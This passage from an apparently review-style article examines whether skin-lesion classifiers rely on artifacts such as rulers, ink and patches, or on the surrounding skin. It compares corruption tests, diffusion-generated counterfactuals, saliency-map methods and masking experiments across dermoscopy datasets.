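The patches don't account for all of that gap. With the patches removed by inpainting, specificity on the same lesions was still 78.8%, 25 points higher than on benign lesions photographed without one. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches were more common beside moles that were easy to diagnose. The photographs with patches may also share a camera, a clinic or a group of patients, and inpainting doesn't remove the traces these leave in the image.

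### Comparing artifacts in the same classifiers

The experiments on ink, rulers, corners and patches used different networks, images and edits, so their effect sizes can't be ranked fairly. Jin and Ghassemi addressed this in 2025 by adding different artifacts to images from three collections (ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2) and comparing how the classifiers responded.

They added the artifacts with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. To train one, a program mixes clean images with random noise:

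*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ·*x* + √(1 − *a*ₜ)·*ε*

Here *x* is the clean image, *ε* is the noise, and *a*ₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The model learns to estimate the noise, so it can start from a noisy image and remove a little at a time until a realistic picture appears. Guiding this process towards a label or description makes the picture show a chosen feature. Jin and Ghassemi's method adds one kind of artifact to produce matched pairs, such as an image without a ruler and its counterpart with one. The difference between the classifier's two outputs measures its response to the ruler.

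Classifiers responded more to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artifacts. This result supports the older experiments, and it is useful because it covers three collections and compares the artifacts within one study. It also suggests that dark corners, although common, may affect classifiers less than ink, rulers and patches do.

The weakness of this method is that a generator may change more than the tester asked for. Rahman and colleagues found this problem in 2026 with a diffusion model that had separate controls for seven lesion features, including pigmentation and a blue-whitish veil. When they increased pigmentation, another network's score for pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but its score for the veil rose by 7.2.

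The generated images also shifted in colour. When generation started from the usual random noise, roughly 80% of the test images had an average colour outside the range that contains 99% of real images. The average colour of the noise largely determined the average colour of the generated image. After Rahman and colleagues corrected the noise, 7% to 13% of the images still fell outside the range.

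Their model generated whole lesions, so the problem may be smaller when a generator only adds a ruler to an existing image. But if the images with and without the ruler also differ in skin colour, that difference would exaggerate or hide the ruler's effect. Pasting the original pixels back everywhere except at the ruler prevents this. A tester should also have the generator redraw the same area as plain skin, and subtract the classifier's response to that change from its response to the ruler.

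Jin and Ghassemi found that models trained on whole images outperformed those trained on only the lesion or only the background. We can't tell from this result whether the background contributed medical context or artifacts, because both can improve performance on a test set from the same collection.

In another experiment, they filtered the images by frequency. Low frequencies are broad changes in colour and brightness, while high frequencies are fine details such as thin hairs and ruler ticks. The classifiers needed the low frequencies to predict melanoma. But these frequencies include the lesion's size and overall colour as well as large patches and broad ink strokes, so the result doesn't show which of these the classifiers used.

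### What networks can detect at the edge of the image

A network can rely on an artifact only if it can recognise it. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tested whether networks can do so by using their hand-labelled images to train a separate network to detect each of the seven artifacts. They trained on ISIC images and tested on both ISIC and the Atlas. They repeated the experiment with a black box covering 90% of each image. In a 299 by 299 pixel image, a centred box of that size leaves a border only about 8 pixels wide. The table gives the AUCs for detecting the artifact, not for detecting melanoma. The Atlas has no coloured patches or gel borders.

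| Artifact | ISIC, whole image | ISIC, 90% covered | Atlas, whole image | Atlas, 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 0.982 | 0.979 | – | – |
| Rulers | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 | 0.623 |
| Ink | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 | 0.501 |
| Dark corners | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 | 0.927 |
| Gel border | 0.934 | 0.796 | – | – |
| Hair | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 | 0.714 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 | 0.633 |

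On ISIC, networks detected patches about as well with 90% of the image covered, and they still found rulers easily. Covering the lesion, even with a cover this large, therefore doesn't hide these artifacts from a network.

The detectors were much worse at finding rulers and ink in the Atlas, even in whole images. They had probably learned how these objects look in ISIC rather than features that rulers and pen marks share across datasets. That fits the scale-bar experiment, where different bar designs had very different effects. A classifier could therefore depend heavily on the rulers in ISIC and be unaffected by those from another clinic.

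These results don't prove that melanoma classifiers use the artifacts, because the researchers trained the detectors specifically to find them. A patch detector may also have learned to recognise other features of images from the clinics that used patches.

Bissoto and colleagues also used a misleading split like the one in their NoiseCrop study, in which the artifacts were correlated with opposite diagnoses in training and testing. On these test images, Inception-v4 had an AUC of 0.526, and ResNet-18, a smaller network, had 0.447, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the area around each lesion with the average training image in both the training and test sets raised the AUCs only to 0.558 and 0.624, respectively.

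Bissoto and colleagues point out that this change doesn't remove artifacts on top of the lesion. Images with dark corners also tend to show larger lesions, so when the split reversed the link between corners and melanoma, it may also have weakened or reversed the link between size and melanoma. A network that used only size could then have failed too.

### Many weak cues or hidden traces of the camera?

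Networks can find the artifacts easily, but each artifact is only modestly correlated with malignancy. Bissoto and colleagues gave two explanations for this. They favoured hidden differences in equipment and procedure, but simple arithmetic shows that the other explanation, many weak cues adding up, is quite plausible.

If each of seven artifacts appeared in 30% of melanomas and 15% of benign lesions, independently of the others, a rule based on one artifact would have an AUC of only 0.575. In a collection where one lesion in five is a melanoma, that artifact's correlation with the diagnosis would be about 0.16. A rule that counts how many of the seven are present would have an AUC of about 0.74, higher than the 0.711 that the network reached with the large box over the lesion.

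Real artifacts aren't independent, some are rare, and the correlations in the labelled images may be weaker than in this example. But a label that records only whether an artifact is present omits details a network can use, such as the colour of a patch or the design of a ruler.

Labelling errors can also distort the correlations. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues say ink is easy to confuse with the lesion itself, because blue-white veil and blue-grey pigment can look like it. Since the veil is on the seven-point checklist, mistaking it for ink could make ink seem more strongly associated with melanoma than it is. They also criticise the 2020 labels for covering only small parts of the two collections and for lacking a defined, repeatable procedure.

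There is also some evidence for hidden differences. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit in which DeGrave and colleagues used generated images and dermatologists' judgement to examine five dermatology classifiers. The classifiers used pigmentation in the lesion, as doctors do, but they also used the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the picture, neither of which is on the list of seven artifacts. Colour balance depends partly on the camera and lighting, so a classifier could easily use it to identify a clinic.

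With the labels in DermArtifactDB, a researcher could now train a simple model on only the seven labels and compare it with a network trained on the surroundings of the same images. If the simple model did about as well, the visible artifacts would be enough to explain the network's performance. If it did much worse, the network would have to be using details that the labels leave out or features that have no label.

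Neither explanation fits the Atlas results well. With the large box over the lesion, the real surroundings raised the AUC on the Atlas by 0.074, although the network had trained only on ISIC. The Atlas has no patches and few dark corners, and detectors trained on ISIC performed poorly on its rulers and ink. There is also no obvious reason why hidden traces of ISIC's cameras would indicate the right diagnosis in the Atlas. Hair might account for part of the gain, as might parts of the lesion that the software's masks missed, although the large box hides most of those. The skin itself might also contribute, since signs of age or sun damage could be related to the diagnosis in both collections.

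## Do saliency maps agree with corruption tests?

Testing one object at a time works only if the tester knows which object to test, and some cues have no name. A saliency map avoids this problem by scoring every region of the image for its influence on the model's output, usually as a heat map laid over the photograph. In dermoscopy, a map that highlights the lesion is weak evidence that the model uses the lesion, though researchers often present it as proof. Different methods produce conflicting maps of the same model, and in one comparison the model with more saliency on the lesion was also more sensitive to background changes.

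### How three methods make a map

*Grad-CAM* uses gradients. The last convolutional layer of a network outputs a stack of small grids, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each recording where one learned pattern appears. The program calculates how much the melanoma score would rise if each value in a grid rose slightly, then averages these gradients over the grid to get a weight *w*ₖ. The map is:

map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ·*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

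Taking the maximum with 0 discards regions that lower the score. For an Inception network and images of 299 by 299 pixels, the grids are only 8 by 8, so each cell stands for a square about 37 pixels wide. But each cell is computed from a much wider area of the photograph, so the surrounding skin can affect a cell over the lesion.

*RISE* covers random parts of the image thousands of times and records the model's probability each time. A region's score is the average probability across the versions where it was visible.

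*Sobol'* divides the image into cells and corrupts each one by a random amount, again many times. A cell's score is its share of the variance in the probability *p*:

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*p* | all other cells)] / Var(*p*)

The numerator measures how much *p* still varies when only cell *i* changes, averaged over the possible states of the other cells.

RISE, Sobol' and Grad-CAM can give different maps even when all of them work correctly. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 when both the lesion and a coloured patch are hidden, 0.8 with only the lesion visible, 0.2 with only the patch visible, and 0.5 with both visible. RISE scores the lesion 0.65, the patch 0.35 and plain skin 0.5, so the patch is the darkest part of its map. Sobol' attributes half the variance to the lesion and half to the patch, because it measures the size of each effect but not its direction. Grad-CAM would probably leave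 the patch out, because the patch lowers the model's probability.

RISE and Sobol' are themselves corruption tests that cover parts of the image without following the lesion's outline, so missingness bias can affect them too. Programs also tend to rescale each map so its highest value is 1. If hiding a ruler changed the probability by 0.04 and hiding the lesion changed it by 0.02, the ruler would be the brightest part of the map, even though neither has much effect.

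*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) shows saliency maps in which a melanoma model's saliency fell on the dark corners of the image. It warns that a map highlighting the lesion doesn't yet justify trust, but suggests that a prediction could be ignored when its map clearly highlights areas off the lesion.

### Three maps of the same classifier

Donde applied all three methods to one Inception-v3 classifier, trained on ISIC 2019 to separate melanomas from other lesions. One person sorted the maps for 40 images, half of them melanomas, into three categories by eye.

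| Method | Mainly on the lesion | Partly on it | Off it | Melanomas with map off the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 19 | 17 | 9 of 20 |
| Sobol' | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 of 20 |
| RISE | 15 | 14 | 11 | 1 of 20 |

The classifier appears to focus outside the lesion in nearly half of the melanomas when judged by Grad-CAM alone, but in none of them when judged by Sobol'.

The categories are loose, and a second rater might have drawn them differently. But the gap between 17 and 4 is unlikely to be due to chance, since an exact McNemar test gives a probability below 1% however many images the two counts share. Donde attributes the differences to the way each method works. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) shows a similar example from breast scans, in which Grad-CAM spread its saliency more widely around a malignant lesion than most other methods did.

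The choice of saliency method also affects whether a new model seems to be an improvement. Donde retrained the classifier on a mixture of ordinary images and lesions cut out and placed on a white background, then again rated 40 maps per method. The number of maps off the lesion fell from 4 to 1 with Sobol' and from 11 to 8 with RISE. It stayed at 17 with Grad-CAM, although the number of Grad-CAM maps mainly on the lesion rose from 4 to 8. Donde concludes that better focus goes with better diagnosis, but three classifiers and one rater are weak evidence for this.

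Donde didn't change the surroundings of these 40 images to see whether the predictions changed, so we can't tell which method was most accurate. The disagreement also undermines the case for ignoring predictions whose maps miss the lesion, since that rule would discard 17 predictions with Grad-CAM, 11 with RISE and 4 with Sobol'. From the classifier's published precision and sensitivity, we would expect about 7 wrong predictions in a sample like this.

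### Saliency and background swaps

Attia and Mukherjee measured both saliency and the effect of repainting the skin, which allows a more direct comparison. They first made saliency maps for 3,000 training images by combining Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) with a second gradient method. In 1,559 of the images (52.0%), more than 40% of the saliency lay in the border.

This may not be strong evidence of reliance on the surroundings, because borders cover much of the image. A border 10% of the image's width on every side covers 36% of a square image, and one of 20% covers 64%. A map with saliency spread evenly across the image could therefore come close to the 40% limit or exceed it. To interpret the 52%, we need to know what share of the saliency would fall in the border of such a map.

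The maps were also unstable. Attia and Mukherjee compared Grad-CAM maps before and after adding noise too faint for a person to see, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical maps. The average was 0.758, and 24.8% of the images scored below 0.7. When they replaced the whole background with dark synthetic skin in a separate set of 120 images, the ordinary model's maps had an average similarity of 0.720. The two averages come from different images and slightly different methods, but they suggest that much of the change in the maps after a background swap could be due to this instability.

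Attia and Mukherjee found that Grad-CAM++ consistently highlighted rulers in HAM10000 images, which they attribute to the method's strong response to sharp edges. The highlighting could also mean that the model was using the rulers, and the map can't show which explanation is right. Removing the ruler from an image and running the model again could show whether the prediction depends on it.

The model retrained on repainted backgrounds changed its answer far less often than the ordinary model when the skin changed colour. Yet on unaltered images, 44% of its saliency fell inside the dermatologists' outlines, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. Someone choosing between the two by saliency would therefore have picked the model that changed its answer more often.

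One possible reason the two disagree is that a saliency map shows which parts of the image influence the model, but not what information it uses from them. A model that responds to the contrast between lesion and skin may have most of its saliency along the lesion's edge. Repainting the skin changes that contrast and therefore the prediction, even though little of the saliency was on the skin. Conversely, because saliency shares always add up to 100%, some can fall on skin that has very little effect on the prediction.

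The comparison involves only two models, and one was retrained on the same kind of synthetic skin that the test used. It shows that the share of saliency inside the lesion can't replace a measurement of how much a model relies on the lesion, though it doesn't show that less saliency there is a good sign.

Attia and Mukherjee also report that the retrained model's saliency maps changed less under the swap, with a similarity of 0.842, and they describe the maps as staying on the lesion. The similarity index can't establish that, because a map fixed on one corner of the frame before and after the swap would score the maximum of 1.

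### Comparing maps across models

Newer audits replace inspection by eye with statistics. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a method called OSCAR, which asks whether a model's saliency resembles that of a model trained to detect the suspected shortcut. It works in three steps:

1. Train one extra model to predict the suspected cue, such as a patient's sex, and a reference model to predict the diagnosis from data in which the cue and the diagnosis are roughly unrelated.
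2. Make maps for both of these and for the audited model, divide every image into the same regions, rank the regions by saliency, and take each region's median rank across the images.
3. Calculate how strongly the audited model's ranking (*A*) correlates with the cue model's (*B*) after allowing for the reference model's (*C*).

The last step uses a partial correlation:

*ρ* = (*r*_AB − *r*_AC·*r*_BC) / √((1 − *r*_AC²)(1 − *r*_BC²))

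If *A* and *B* each correlate at 0.5 with the reference, a correlation of 0.8 between them gives a *ρ* of 0.73. A correlation of 0.25 between them gives a *ρ* of 0, because the reference accounts for all of that correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, with training data that strongly linked the cue to the label. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. The correlations fell as the researchers added counterexamples to the face and X-ray training data, while accuracy on the worst-served group rose. Enough pooled maps can therefore track a known bias. OSCAR has no results for dermoscopy, and it assumes that a region shows roughly the same thing in every image. This is true of cropped faces and of dark corners in dermoscopy, but not of a ruler that may lie on any side of the lesion.

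A later paper from the same group, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), does include dermoscopy. Its method makes the comparison separately for each image and then groups images with similar patterns. The researchers trained models to separate melanomas from moles in ISIC 2019, using data in which 80% of the moles came from HAM10000 and 80% of the melanomas from a Barcelona collection, BCN_20000. The suspected cue was the collection each image came from, which a separate model could identify with 99% accuracy.

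The groups helped identify images that the models were likely to misclassify. Achara and colleagues measured each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained 40.2% of the errors made by ViT-B/16, a transformer, and 31.5% of those made by a ResNet-50. But two separately trained ResNet-50s shared only 26% of their riskiest images, little more than the 20% expected by chance.

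They also checked the maps with a corruption test. They divided each image into 256 cells and covered 32 that the maps linked to the collection, 32 that the maps linked to the diagnosis, or 32 random cells outside the first set. The table shows the change in accuracy on ISIC 2019, in percentage points, using the maps for groups of images.

| Cells covered | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the collection | −0.3 | +0.6 |
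| Linked to the diagnosis | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Random | −3.6 | −0.5 |

For ResNet-50 on dermoscopy images, covering random cells did more harm than covering the cells that the saliency maps marked as important for the diagnosis. On bird photographs, the maps and the corruption test agreed much better. The same network lost 26.5 points when the researchers covered the cells marked as important and 8.7 when they covered random ones. Covering scattered cells may make an image more unfamiliar to a network than covering cells clustered in the middle of the frame, which could explain part of the dermoscopy result. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that covering can make images unfamiliar, and they warn against treating the maps as causal evidence.

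The cue may also have no specific location. Achara and colleagues note that colour, resolution and texture can all reveal a collection. The HAM10000 images measure 600 by 450 pixels and the Barcelona images 1,024 by 1,024, and the researchers resized them all to a square. If they did so without cropping or padding, every HAM10000 lesion became a third taller relative to its width. A model could then recognise the collection from the lesion's shape, and a saliency map centred on the lesion would not reveal this.

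### Auditing named concepts

For cues without a location, a tester can examine the network's internal activity instead of image regions. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of labelled concepts, such as "ruler", together with the diagnosis. At each layer, the method finds the directions of activity that vary most closely with combinations of these labels, then divides the variance among the concepts. When two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared variance to the stronger one, so a concept that merely accompanies another is assigned little. It also reports how much variance the list leaves unexplained.

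Rane and colleagues tested this on ISIC 2019 by adding an artificial microscope-lens artifact to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and training a network on each version. They measured each network's reliance on the artifact directly, as the accuracy it lost when they removed the artifact from the test images. This loss grew from 0.2 points when 10% of the melanoma training images had the artifact to 7.0 points when 90% did. ICON, an internal audit, also showed an increase. The artifact's share of the last-layer total for all listed concepts rose from about 0% to 43%, so the audit agreed with the image test here.

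The more important check used a network that had never trained on the artifact. Its early layers still registered the artifact, but ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. The usual method, a linear probe, tests whether a simple classifier can read a concept from the network's activity. For the same network, the probe's figure reached 12% when the artifact often accompanied melanoma in the test images, even though the network couldn't have learned to rely on the artifact.

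ICON doesn't show where in the image a concept appears, and it can only detect concepts on the list. It also assumes that the network represents concepts linearly. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests.

### Using a map to choose the next test

Maps are most useful before a corruption test, when the tester is still looking for cues. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) studies coloured patches but also reports that the networks had learned to use rulers, which appeared in roughly 13% of cancer images and 5% of benign ones. Maps can also help once the tester has identified a cue. *Global Saliency* (2019) adds up the saliency on ink and finds that, for some diagnoses, accuracy is lower when saliency on ink is high.

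Measuring how much a cue matters requires changing the image. Dreyer and colleagues found that the two most influential colour components in their skin-lesion classifier contributed 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average. But their red tint lowered accuracy on melanomas by 20.6 points, which nobody could have predicted from those percentages, although the tint affected more than those two components.

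A mammography audit, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), tests the saliency map and the model separately. To test the map, it removes pixels from most to least salient, then in the reverse order, and compares how far the score falls. To test the model's reliance on the lesion, it fills in the lesion with surrounding tissue, measures the change in score, and subtracts the average change from filling in up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere. If filling in the lesion lowered the score by 1.8 and filling in the other areas lowered it by 0.3 on average, the reliance specific to the lesion would be 1.5. The audit also includes maps from networks with random weights, because a pattern that still appears in those maps can't come from anything the model learned.

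The same approach would settle the disagreement among Donde's maps. A tester would use expert masks to replace the area around the lesion in each of the 40 images, then record how much each raw score changed. If the scores changed no more for the 17 images with Grad-CAM maps off the lesion than for the other 23, those maps would not indicate which predictions depend on the surroundings.

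## Is the skin around a lesion ever legitimate evidence?

Using the surrounding skin isn't necessarily a flaw in a model, because dermatologists use it too. The best-documented example is sun-damaged skin, which helps doctors recognise actinic keratosis, a scaly growth that can develop into skin cancer. The case for using it is weaker for telling moles from melanomas, the task in most experiments so far. Models trained on the lesion alone can do about as well at that task as models trained on whole images.

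### What doctors learn from the surrounding skin

Ultraviolet light causes most actinic keratoses, so the skin nearby usually shows other damage. *Histopathological Variants of Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma* lists thinning, uneven pigment and visible small blood vessels as forms of this damage. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Diagnosis of Actinic Keratosis*, Conforti, Ambrosio and colleagues (2024) report that more than 80% of these growths are on skin with long sun exposure, such as the face, scalp and hands. Sun damage nearby is a less reliable sign of Bowen's disease, a related early cancer. *The HAM10000 dataset* notes that a virus causes some cases, and the skin around those need not be sun-damaged.

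Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested whether people could use this cue. They had trained a network to recognise seven kinds of lesion, and its Grad-CAM maps showed more saliency outside the lesion for actinic keratosis than for other diagnoses. They then taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage in the background. The students' accuracy rose from 32.5% to 47.3% on pigmented actinic keratosis and from 55.2% to 59.1% overall. Practice might explain part of the gain, but it should have helped with every diagnosis, and most of the improvement came from actinic keratoses. The students' results show that the cue is useful, though the maps don't prove that the network used it.

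The skin around a lesion can show the patient's skin type, which affects both the risk of some lesions and their expected appearance. Actinic keratoses are more common in fair skin that burns easily, and *Pigmented Actinic Keratosis* reports that patients with lighter skin usually have the unpigmented form. Doctors can also judge a lesion's colour against the surrounding skin. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that this comparison helps with classification.

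The signs of melanoma vary with body site. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Based Approach* lists an irregular pigment network as a common sign on the trunk and limbs, and pigment along the skin's ridges as a sign on the palms and soles. In *Dermoscopic characteristics of melanoma*, dermatologists in Graz applied extra criteria to lesions on the face, palms and soles. A doctor knows which part of the body the lesion is on, but a program given only the photograph has to infer this from features such as pores or ridges in the nearby skin.

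Doctors also compare a lesion with the patient's other moles, looking for an "ugly duckling" that doesn't match. *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* explains that this comparison can prevent false alarms, because an atypical appearance is less worrying if all of a patient's moles look atypical. *A protocol for annotation of total body photography for machine learning* describes a program that makes this comparison using a network's internal features for every mole on the body. A dermoscopy image usually shows only one lesion, so the skin around it contains little of this evidence.

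The transition from lesion to skin also matters. In *The Pink Rim Sign* (Rader, Payne and colleagues, 2014), three observers checked 1,290 images and found pink in the outer part of 14.5% of melanomas and 6.3% of benign lesions. The rim belongs to the lesion, but a mask drawn slightly too tight would remove it.

Most of this evidence doesn't show that surrounding skin helps tell melanomas from moles. Maron and colleagues note that sun-damaged or aged skin is associated with a higher risk of skin cancer, but a risk factor may add little once the lesion is visible. Pathologists use sun-damaged tissue to tell moles from melanomas, according to *Non-Melanocytic Histopathological Clues for Melanoma Diagnosis* (2026), but they examine it under a microscope.

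### Context, distorted cues and artifacts

Sun damage and body site are medically meaningful context because they are facts about the patient. Rulers, ink, patches and dark corners are artifacts that come from how someone took the picture or what a doctor suspected.

Some cues have medical meaning, but photography distorts them. Apparent size, which explained much of the success of the hidden-lesion networks, changes with the zoom, and skin colour changes with the lighting and the camera. Even accurately measured size has limits as evidence. *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions* cites a study that found 23 melanomas among 206 pigmented lesions less than 3 mm across.

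An object in the image, such as a ruler, can provide good or bad evidence depending on how a program uses it. A program that raises the melanoma score because a ruler is present is using a shortcut, but one that uses the ruler's ticks to convert pixels into millimetres is correcting for differences in image scale.

### Training on the lesion alone

If the surroundings contain useful context, removing them from both the training and test images should lower performance. Mahbod and colleagues tried this with EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on 2,150 training images and 600 test images from ISIC 2017. They prepared the training images with expert masks, and the test images with either expert masks or masks drawn by software. The table gives the AUC for melanoma.

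| Images | Expert masks | Software masks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no mask | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Surroundings black | 0.825 | 0.790 |
| Surroundings black, cropped to the lesion | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| Cropped to the lesion, skin visible | 0.864 | 0.871 |
| Cropped 1.4 times wider, skin visible | 0.894 | 0.887 |

Using expert masks to black out the skin around the lesions lowered the AUC by a statistically significant 0.047. Cropping the blacked-out images eliminated the drop, even though it restored no skin. The drop probably occurred because shrinking the full frame to 448 by 448 pixels left many lesions small and lacking detail.

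The extra detail could also have hidden a loss of context, so it is fairer to compare images at the same zoom. With expert masks, the tightly cropped images scored 0.864 with skin visible and 0.875 without it, so there is no sign that the skin helped. With software masks, they scored 0.871 with skin and 0.850 without it. Removing the skin seemed to lower the score only when the masks were worse, which suggests that mask errors caused the drop. These differences are small for a test with only 117 melanomas.

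The black backgrounds may not have removed every trace of the skin. Mahbod and colleagues first corrected the colours of each image by assuming that the average colour of a picture is grey. The correction uses the whole image, so a pink background or a large ink stroke slightly changes the colours inside the lesion.

### Whole images and cut-out lesions on other collections

Maron and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on either whole images or lesions cut out by software, using HAM10000 or ISIC 2017. They tested each classifier on external images prepared in the same way as its training images. The table shows averages over five runs.

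| Training and test images | Balanced accuracy, whole | Balanced accuracy, lesion only | AUC, whole | AUC, lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, held-out images | 89.4% | 87.6% | 0.964 | 0.950 |
| HAM10000, tested on ISIC | 58.9% | 61.0% | 0.636 | 0.628 |
| HAM10000, tested on PH2 | 63.2% | 84.4% | 0.894 | 0.928 |
| HAM10000, tested on German hospitals | 75.7% | 71.1% | 0.857 | 0.825 |
| ISIC, held-out images | 80.0% | 77.1% | 0.890 | 0.839 |
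| ISIC, tested on HAM10000 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 0.851 | 0.827 |
| ISIC, tested on PH2 | 83.7% | 86.4% | 0.912 | 0.947 |
| ISIC, tested on German hospitals | 74.6% | 68.7% | 0.814 | 0.880 |

Classifiers did better with whole images than with cut-out lesions on held-out images from the training collection. When Maron and colleagues pooled the external images, classifiers did better with cut-out lesions, scoring 69.9% versus 57.6% after training on HAM10000 and 78.2% versus 77.6% after training on ISIC. Shortcuts in the surroundings would produce this pattern, because they help on images like those in the training set but fail on images from other sources.

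The individual comparisons make that conclusion less secure. Cut-out lesions had the higher balanced accuracy in only three of the six external comparisons, and the large pooled advantage after training on HAM10000 came mostly from PH2. Even there, the gap was 21 points in balanced accuracy but only 0.034 in AUC. The whole-image classifiers ranked most PH2 lesions correctly but gave too many moles high scores, as they would if dark corners raised every score.

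Maron and colleagues suggest that poor masks may have hurt the lesion-only classifiers on images from the German hospitals, but they had no expert masks to check this. For the classifiers trained on ISIC, the AUCs point to a badly placed threshold instead. Using only the lesion lowered their balanced accuracy by 5.9 points but raised their AUC from 0.814 to 0.880. They therefore ranked the lesions better, which wouldn't be expected if the masks had cut away much of the lesions. For the classifiers trained on HAM10000, both measures fell, so mask errors and lost context remain possible explanations.

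### Cropping without blacking out the skin

*The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs* (Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, 2020) reports a larger set of masking tests on moles and melanomas, using VGG16 networks trained on 7,818 ISIC 2018 images. Blacking out the outer 30% of each image lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.2%. The researchers took this as evidence of bias at the image border.

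The same researchers repeated the test on the same images in *Crop it, but not too much* (2021). This time the drop in accuracy, from 90.2% to 89.8%, wasn't significant, and they no longer claimed that removing the border harmed performance. A drop of two or three points in one experiment may therefore depend on details of the training. The 2021 result doesn't show that ordinary models ignore the border, because a network trained without it can learn to use other cues.

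The 2021 study also compared cropping with masking, using software masks for training and testing:

| Images | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.944 | 92.6% |
| Surroundings black | 0.936 | 90.5% |
| Cropped to the lesion, skin visible | 0.961 | 94.7% |
| Cropped to the lesion, surroundings black | 0.915 | 84.5% |

Nunnari and colleagues suggest that a network needs some healthy skin in view to support a benign answer. They base this on saliency for moles, which fell mostly on the skin when it was visible and on the lesion when it wasn't. They didn't test whether changing the visible skin changed the network's answers.

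The loss of skin can't be the whole explanation. Both sets of blacked-out images show the same lesion pixels and no other skin, yet the cropped set's AUC is 0.021 lower, even though its images have more detail. Cropping removes differences in apparent size, which may have mattered more once the skin was gone.

Mask errors are another possible cause, since enlarging the lesion also enlarges any mistakes along its edge. When the skin stays visible, the mask only sets the position of a rectangle, so small mistakes hardly matter. The results of Mahbod and colleagues fit this explanation. Switching from expert to software masks lowered AUC by 0.025 to 0.035 when the surroundings were black, but by no more than 0.007 when the skin was visible.

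None of these experiments included actinic keratosis, the disease for which there is the best evidence that surrounding skin helps diagnosis. Lesion-only training might do more harm to a classifier that has to recognise this disease.

### Lost shortcut, lost context or bad masks?

The averaged-background experiment by Bissoto and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret a fall in performance. They kept the lesion visible and replaced its surroundings with the average training image, and the AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Atlas. Lesion size can't explain these drops, because every lesion kept its original size and position.

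The drops have three plausible explanations, which predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | Same collection | Collection with different photographic habits | Better masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost a shortcut | AUC falls | AUC holds steady or rises | The drop remains |
| The model lost useful context | AUC falls | AUC falls | The drop remains |
| The masks damaged the lesions | AUC falls | AUC falls | The drop shrinks |

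Averaging the surroundings caused a drop of 0.064 on the Atlas, compared with 0.048 on ISIC. The drop on the Atlas should have been small if the networks had lost only shortcuts specific to ISIC. This favours lost context or mask errors, although the difference between the two drops is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

Mask errors probably explain part of the drop on the Atlas. Bissoto and colleagues had expert masks for ISIC but only software masks for the Atlas, and the same mismatch lowered Mahbod and colleagues' results by up to 0.035. Subtracting that amount would leave a drop of about 0.03 on the Atlas, which is smaller than the drop on ISIC and consistent with some loss of ISIC shortcuts. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different networks and images. Expert masks for the 872 Atlas images would give a much better estimate.

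Bissoto and colleagues accept that the skin around a lesion may contain legitimate information, and Jin and Ghassemi's comparison of image regions does not settle whether it does.

### When an external test can't separate them

Testing a model on images from other clinics helps separate artifacts from legitimate evidence in the surrounding skin, because artifacts depend on local habits while the biology of a disease is much the same everywhere. If a model gains accuracy from stickers, it will lose that gain at a clinic that never uses them, but it should keep some of any gain that comes from recognising sun damage.

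The test fails when both clinics have the same habits, because removing a shared shortcut lowers the AUC at both, just as removing useful context would. A shortcut shared by ISIC and the Atlas could therefore explain part of the drop on the Atlas. It probably wouldn't involve ink or rulers, because detectors trained on ISIC recognised them poorly in the Atlas.

Real context can also be useful at one clinic but not at another. Suppose sun damage surrounds 90% of actinic keratoses at two clinics. It surrounds 20% of other lesions at the first, which treats mostly young people, and 80% at the second, which treats older people in a sunny region. The cue is then very useful at the first clinic and nearly useless at the second, although it has the same medical cause at both. A fall in AUC at the second clinic wouldn't prove that the model had learned an artifact.

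### A standard for judging the response

A workable standard is to count a classifier's response to a change outside the lesion as a fault if that change should not affect the diagnosis. To apply it, a tester first asks dermatologists whether changing a particular cue should matter, then changes only that cue and leaves the lesion as it was.

For cues that should matter, the size of the response counts too. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its raw score *s* is the logarithm of the odds of melanoma. Adding a cue should then change the score by:

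Δ*s* = ln( [*a*/(1 − *a*)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)] )

Here *a* is the share of melanomas with the cue and *b* is the share of benign lesions with it, among lesions that otherwise look alike. With Rader and colleagues' figures for pink at the lesion's edge, *a* is 0.145 and *b* is 0.063, so the score should rise by about 0.9, which would raise a probability of 30% to about 52%. The justified rise is smaller if a lesion's other features already reflect the cue.

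The same formula applies to actinic keratosis. In the two-clinic example, sun damage should raise the score by 3.6 at the first clinic and by only 0.8 at the second. A model trained at the first clinic would give sun damage too much weight at the second, even though it had learned a real medical sign.

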